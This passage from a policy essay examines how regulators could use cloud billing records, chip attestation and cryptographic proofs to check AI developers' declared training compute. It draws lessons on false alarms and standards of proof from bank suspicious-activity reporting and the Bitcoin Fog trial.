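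In chip attestation, the chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, using a secret key the manufacturer built into it. An examiner can check the signature without trusting the developer. Ansari notes that the H100 already has such features, but that the versions he reviewed didn't support jobs spread over many GPUs. The H100 also has counters for its operations, so an examiner wouldn't need to guess utilisation. Engineers designed the counters for finding faults, so a developer with access to the chip's firmware might be able to change the readings.

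Power monitoring works on any chip, including those that a state or a developer owns. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests fitting existing equipment with meters that detect tampering, but notes that the meters can't show what the chips are computing. The classifiers that recognise training from power use may help, although researchers have tested them only on small systems or in simulations.

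Cryptographic proof could give much stronger evidence about a declared run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a system that would keep the model and its data secret:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes, or short codes, of the training data, the model's design and its starting parameters.
2. During training, the developer also publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step, while a separate device hashes the traffic between servers.
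3. An auditor picks steps at random. The developer repeats the calculations and produces a mathematical proof that they match the hashes.

They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because the chips would have to give exactly the same result each time. Baker and colleagues had reported a far higher estimate for older methods, about 500,000 times the original computing. But nobody has built the full system, and the first version would cover only the pretraining of dense models at one site, leaving other models and the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining for later versions.

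Even a perfect proof of this kind would cover only the runs that a developer submits, and a company that wanted to hide a model would not submit its training run. Cloud records could still show how many computing hours the declared runs leave unexplained, so they would work well alongside a proof that confirms what a declared run did.

### The case for using billing records now

The main argument for billing records is that they already exist, so an examiner doesn't have to design a chip or put a device in every data centre. The UN board considers it technically feasible for providers to check a developer's notification before supplying large amounts of computing. But it found that expert estimates for hardware verification between states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

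Billing records also cover past training runs. A network tap installed in 2028 can't show how a company trained a model in 2026, and a cryptographic proof needs hashes that the developer published at the time. If a provider has kept its records, an examiner can still add up the computing hours for a run that ended before anybody suspected it.

The records also come from the cloud provider, not the developer. That is less of an advantage if the provider owns part of the developer, but the developer would still need the provider's help to falsify a record. The false record would also have to be consistent with the provider's revenue, its electricity use and the hours it sold to other customers on the same chips.

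### Buyers for whom the check is informative

The check is most informative for a developer that rents at ordinary prices and uses roughly enough computing for one run near the threshold. Northlake is one example. Its 9 million H100-hours are enough for only one such run at typical utilisation, so a missing account or a mislabelled job could change the result. New companies that rent a few thousand chips are in a similar position, and regulators may have little other information about them.

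The records can be enough to clear a small customer. A company that rented 150 H100s for a whole year would have used less than the minimum of 1.4 million GPU-hours for 10²⁵ FLOP, so the examiner can rule it out unless it has other accounts or its own chips.

The largest renters leave many payments to trace, but an examiner can learn little about any one model from the totals. At 40% utilisation, Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 could have performed 10²⁵ FLOP in about six hours and 10²⁶ in two and a half days. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. At $2.74 an hour and 40% utilisation, that would buy about 5×10²⁷ FLOP, or fifty runs of 10²⁶. An examiner can't use payments on this scale to test Anthropic's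 statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The examiner would need job logs, and would use the provider's record of hours mainly to check that the logs were complete.

Payment records would mostly miss training by Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, except on capacity they rent from others, but these companies are already known to be able to train large models. A less familiar developer that buys its own chips is a harder problem. The seller's records would reveal the purchase, but after that the examiner would depend on power data, inspections and people inside the company.

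## Acting on a mismatch: false alarms and standards of proof

Even when a developer rents all its chips, a gap between the records and the declaration can come from accounts grouped wrongly, a missing account or a poor estimate of utilisation. Probably very few developers hide training runs, which makes it less likely that any given gap comes from one. The examiner therefore needs to decide how much evidence each possible response requires.

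### Why most flags would be wrong

In this invented example, five of 2,000 large buyers of computing are hiding a run they should have declared. A test that catches 80% of hidden runs and wrongly flags 2% of honest buyers would flag four of the five, but also about 40 of the 1,995 honest buyers, so only 9% of the flags would be right.

The examiner then gives the flagged buyers a second test, which catches 80% of hidden runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest buyers.

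| Stage | Buyers hiding a run | Honest buyers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 4 | 40 | 9% |
| Second test, with independent errors | 3.2 | 2 | 62% |
| Second test, repeating half of the first test's false alarms | 3.2 | 21 | 13% |

The last row shows what can happen if both tests use the same account groups. Suppose half of the 40 false alarms came from grouping errors, such as merging a reseller's customers into one buyer. The first test added up each group's GPU-hours, and the second adds up its payments. Both totals include accounts that belong to other buyers, so the second test flags all 20 of those groups again, plus one of the other 20 honest buyers. Similarly, if the examiner has missed the links between a guilty buyer's accounts, both totals will be too small.

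A better second test would start from different evidence, such as which servers exchanged data. Alternatively, another analyst could regroup the accounts without seeing the first analyst's clusters, although the same false ownership record could mislead both analysts.

The results also depend on the number of hidden runs, which nobody knows. About half of the first test's flags would be correct if there were 50 hidden runs instead of five, and about 2% would be if there were only one.

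### Banks' experience with false alarms

Banks have dealt with this problem for decades. Their software flags unusual transactions, employees review the alerts, and the bank sends a suspicious-activity report to the US Treasury's FinCEN if the suspicion remains.

There seems to be no official figure for the share of alerts that prove false. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring* puts it at 90–95%, but the company sells software to reduce false alerts. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 US banks that reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The group wants lighter rules, and its figures don't show that the unreported alerts were false, since a bank can close an alert about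 a real launderer.

US institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2025 financial year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN. About 1.25 million of the 2025 reports mentioned structuring.

Some of these reports are probably defensive. A regulator may fine a bank for failing to report a launderer, but is much less likely to punish it for reporting an innocent customer. The economist Előd Takáts argued in 2011 that high fines can lead banks to "cry wolf", filing so many reports that the authorities struggle to find the useful ones. In October 2025, US regulators issued guidance to help institutions reduce unnecessary filings, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. The regulators told banks that transactions near the $10,000 threshold do not by themselves require a report.

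Cloud providers would have the same incentive if a law fined them for failing to report suspicious customers. Requiring them to report every buyer above a fixed number of GPU-hours would remove much of that incentive, because they wouldn't have to judge anyone's motives. US banks already report large cash transactions on this basis.

### How much criminal money governments seize

Published estimates suggest that governments seize very little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized less than 1% of it, and probably about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that authorities in the EU froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds and eventually confiscated 1.1%.

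These estimates are weak because nobody can observe total criminal profits. Europol divided incomplete seizure records by an estimate of €110 billion a year. If the true profits were half as large, the share confiscated would double. The figures support the conclusion that most criminal money escapes seizure, but they aren't precise enough to compare countries or judge small changes in policy.

Defenders of bank reporting reply that seizure totals leave out the crimes that reporting deters and the investigations it helps later. Deterrence is very hard to measure, because somebody who decides not to launder money leaves no record. There is some evidence on investigations. FinCEN reports that 11.7% of the cases opened by the US tax agency's criminal investigators in 2025 began with a filing from a bank or other business, and that in 88.6% of cases there was at least one filing about the main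 subject.

The difference suggests that filings more often add to an investigation than start one. But a filing about a suspect may not have helped at all. In two-thirds of the cases, the main subject appeared in a report of a large cash transaction, which banks must file even when nothing looks suspicious.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calculates a success rate of 0.02% by dividing 5,957 arrests by 28.7 million filings. This is too harsh, because 21.5 million of the filings were routine cash reports and the arrest count includes only the FBI's. Better figures are hard to get. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found that law enforcement agencies largely don't collect data on how the reports affect their cases, according to ABA Banking Journal (2022).

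Surveys are more favourable. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that more than 72% of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies used the reports in investigations. In FinCEN's own 2025 survey, 91% of respondents who searched the reports found the information valuable. But GAO has warned that FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022 may be unreliable, because only 2% to 10% of those surveyed responded.

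Cloud records may also be more useful for checking an existing suspicion than for finding a new one. In the example above, a random large buyer has a one in 400 chance of hiding a run, and a flag from the first test raises that to 9%. If a credible whistleblower's report had already raised the chance to one in five, the same flag would raise it to 91%.

### The Bitcoin Fog prosecution

In *United States v. Sterlingov*, a court had to decide whether to admit clustering evidence from software with no recorded error rate. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running the mixer Bitcoin Fog. According to Money Laundering News, their experts used Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing software, to identify more than 900,000 of the mixer's addresses.

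The defence argued that nobody had peer-reviewed Reactor and that its false positive rate was unknown. Elizabeth Bisbee, a Chainalysis investigator, testified in June 2023 that she couldn't give any error rates and knew of no published evidence of the software's accuracy. The pseudonymous columnist L33tz, a critic of the company, reports that Chainalysis later confirmed it had not recorded its false positives and false negatives.

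Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence in February 2024. Under US federal rules, the side calling an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not to meet the requirements for reliability. Schwinger (2024), in *When blockchain analytics meet the ‘Daubert’ test*, explains how Moss applied the four usual factors:

- **Testing:** experts for both sides had been able to largely reproduce Reactor's results.
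- **Peer review:** academics widely accept the common-input rule, although they had not reviewed Reactor itself.
- **Error rate:** undercover transactions and another company's software supported the results, even without a measured rate.
- **General acceptance:** police and businesses widely use blockchain tracing, and many treat Chainalysis as an industry standard.

The last reason is the weakest, because many people can use a tool without knowing how accurate it is. Schwartz (2024), in *Crypto tracing is revolutionizing crime-fighting, but critics call it a ‘junk science.’*, calls some of this logic circular. The defence's own expert, who worked for a rival tracing company, agreed that the common-input rule was "highly reliable", but thought Reactor's method of recognising a service by its behaviour was prone to error. Mastercard, which owned her employer, withdrew her testimony shortly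 before the judge issued his written opinion.

Several kinds of evidence supported the clusters. A cooperating defendant in a position to check clustered addresses found 99.9146% of them correct. An FBI analyst testified that subpoenaed exchange records routinely confirmed Reactor's attributions. The FBI also sent money through Bitcoin Fog and identified five of its addresses by hand. Reactor had attributed four of them to the service and left out the fifth.

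The last test is encouraging but very small. Even if a quarter of Reactor's attributions were wrong, four independent ones would all be right about 32% of the time. The cooperating defendant's figure is more impressive, but it only measures how many of the clustered addresses were correct and doesn't count those the software missed.

Moss's ruling only let the jury hear the evidence. To convict Sterlingov, the jury needed proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard. It also heard about his forum posts, materials found in his possession and the IP addresses behind various accounts. The jury convicted him in March 2024, and he was sentenced to 12 years and six months that November, according to the IRS's *Bitcoin Fog operator sentenced for money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Schwartz cautions that a case based on blockchain tracing alone could end differently.

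On appeal, the judges asked how the government had linked Sterlingov himself to Bitcoin Fog. Part of its evidence was that someone had used the same IP address to log in to his personal account and, within a minute, to an account connected with Bitcoin Fog. The defence said the address probably belonged to a VPN, which lets many customers share one address.

*Sterlingov Appeal*, by L33tz and Baydakova, reports that at the hearing in May 2026, one judge asked why an expert could call a single user "likely" without knowing how often such overlaps happen by chance. In record linkage, this missing rate is *u*, the rate at which unrelated accounts match. The appeals court still upheld the conviction later in 2026 and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

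An examiner who says that two cloud accounts "probably" have one buyer should expect the same question. To prepare, the examiner could ask cooperative companies to open accounts under different names, then see whether an analyst links them correctly. The analyst should also get some accounts that look related but have different buyers, since a test with only true links can't measure how often the analyst links accounts wrongly.

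### A ladder of responses

Müller and colleagues distinguish between using clusters to support a criminal suspicion, to seize assets temporarily, and to prove a case at trial. They say prosecutors and judges should consider the method's reliability in each case. An examiner could similarly require stronger evidence when the consequences for the developer are more serious.

| Response | Evidence needed | Harm if the examiner is wrong |
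|---|---|---|
| Query to the developer | A mismatch that remains after rechecking the accounts and calculations | Some staff time |
| Request for job logs | An inadequate answer, or a second test that doesn't rely on the same groups | The developer has to reveal confidential work |
| Inspection | Missing logs, or logs that conflict with the provider's records | Disruption, and possibly public suspicion |
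| Penalty | Proof of what the developer trained, how much compute counted, and which duty it broke | A large fine and lasting damage to its reputation |

With the invented figures above, the examiner could reasonably query all 44 flagged buyers, even though about 40 are honest. The query should ask for a list of accounts and an explanation of the hours, without accusing anyone.

A query could also tip off a guilty developer, who might then delete evidence. Before contacting the developer, the examiner should try to make sure the provider will keep its records. US law lets a government agency require a cloud provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and the agency can extend that period by another 90.

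If the developer's answer doesn't explain the mismatch, the examiner can ask for job logs from only the relevant weeks, which is easier to justify than a broader request and reveals less about unrelated research. A developer that lies in reply risks a fine, and the lie may be easier to prove than a hidden run.

Inspectors could check whether the logs match the servers and whether the developer has left out any jobs. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models don't expressly include visiting a data centre, so inspectors would probably need the owner's consent or another authority's help.

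Fining every buyer that failed both tests would punish about two honest companies along with three guilty ones. A penalty therefore needs evidence about the particular model, such as authenticated job logs, consistent usage records or staff testimony. The EU AI Act also requires the Commission to find that a developer acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. An honest estimate that turned out wrong may not meet that standard.

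If the Commission establishes that a model passed the threshold but can't show that the developer was at fault, it can still designate the model as posing systemic risk.

### The right to contest a grouping

A developer should be able to challenge the grouping of accounts as soon as it receives a query, because one wrong account can create the whole mismatch. In the earlier surplus example, Northlake's 6.4 million H100-hours give at least 6.8×10²⁴ FLOP, but its declaration allows at most 5.2×10²⁴.

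Northlake replies that one account, with 2 million of the hours, belongs to another start-up backed by the same investor. Without that account, the total falls to 4.7×10²⁴ FLOP and the records are consistent with the declaration.

To make such a challenge, Northlake needs to know which accounts the examiner has grouped and why. In Sterlingov's case, the court found that the defence had received extensive information about Reactor and had a chance to verify its results. A cloud examiner may have to share less, because the disputed account could belong to a competitor. If it does, the examiner could tell Northlake which signals linked the accounts and let an independent reviewer see the competitor's records.

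The examiner should have to prove that the accounts belong together. Northlake can show who controls its own accounts, but it may be unable to prove that it doesn't control a stranger's. Someone other than the original analyst should decide the challenge. The examiner should then recalculate the total before asking for logs or taking any further step.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. A grouping error could lead a company to hand over confidential logs before either protection applies.

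If Northlake wins, the examiner should record that the two accounts have different buyers, so the software doesn't merge them again through another link. The examiner should also count the groupings that turn out to be wrong, which Chainalysis had not done. The count would still miss some errors, because a developer has no reason to point out an account that the examiner failed to find.
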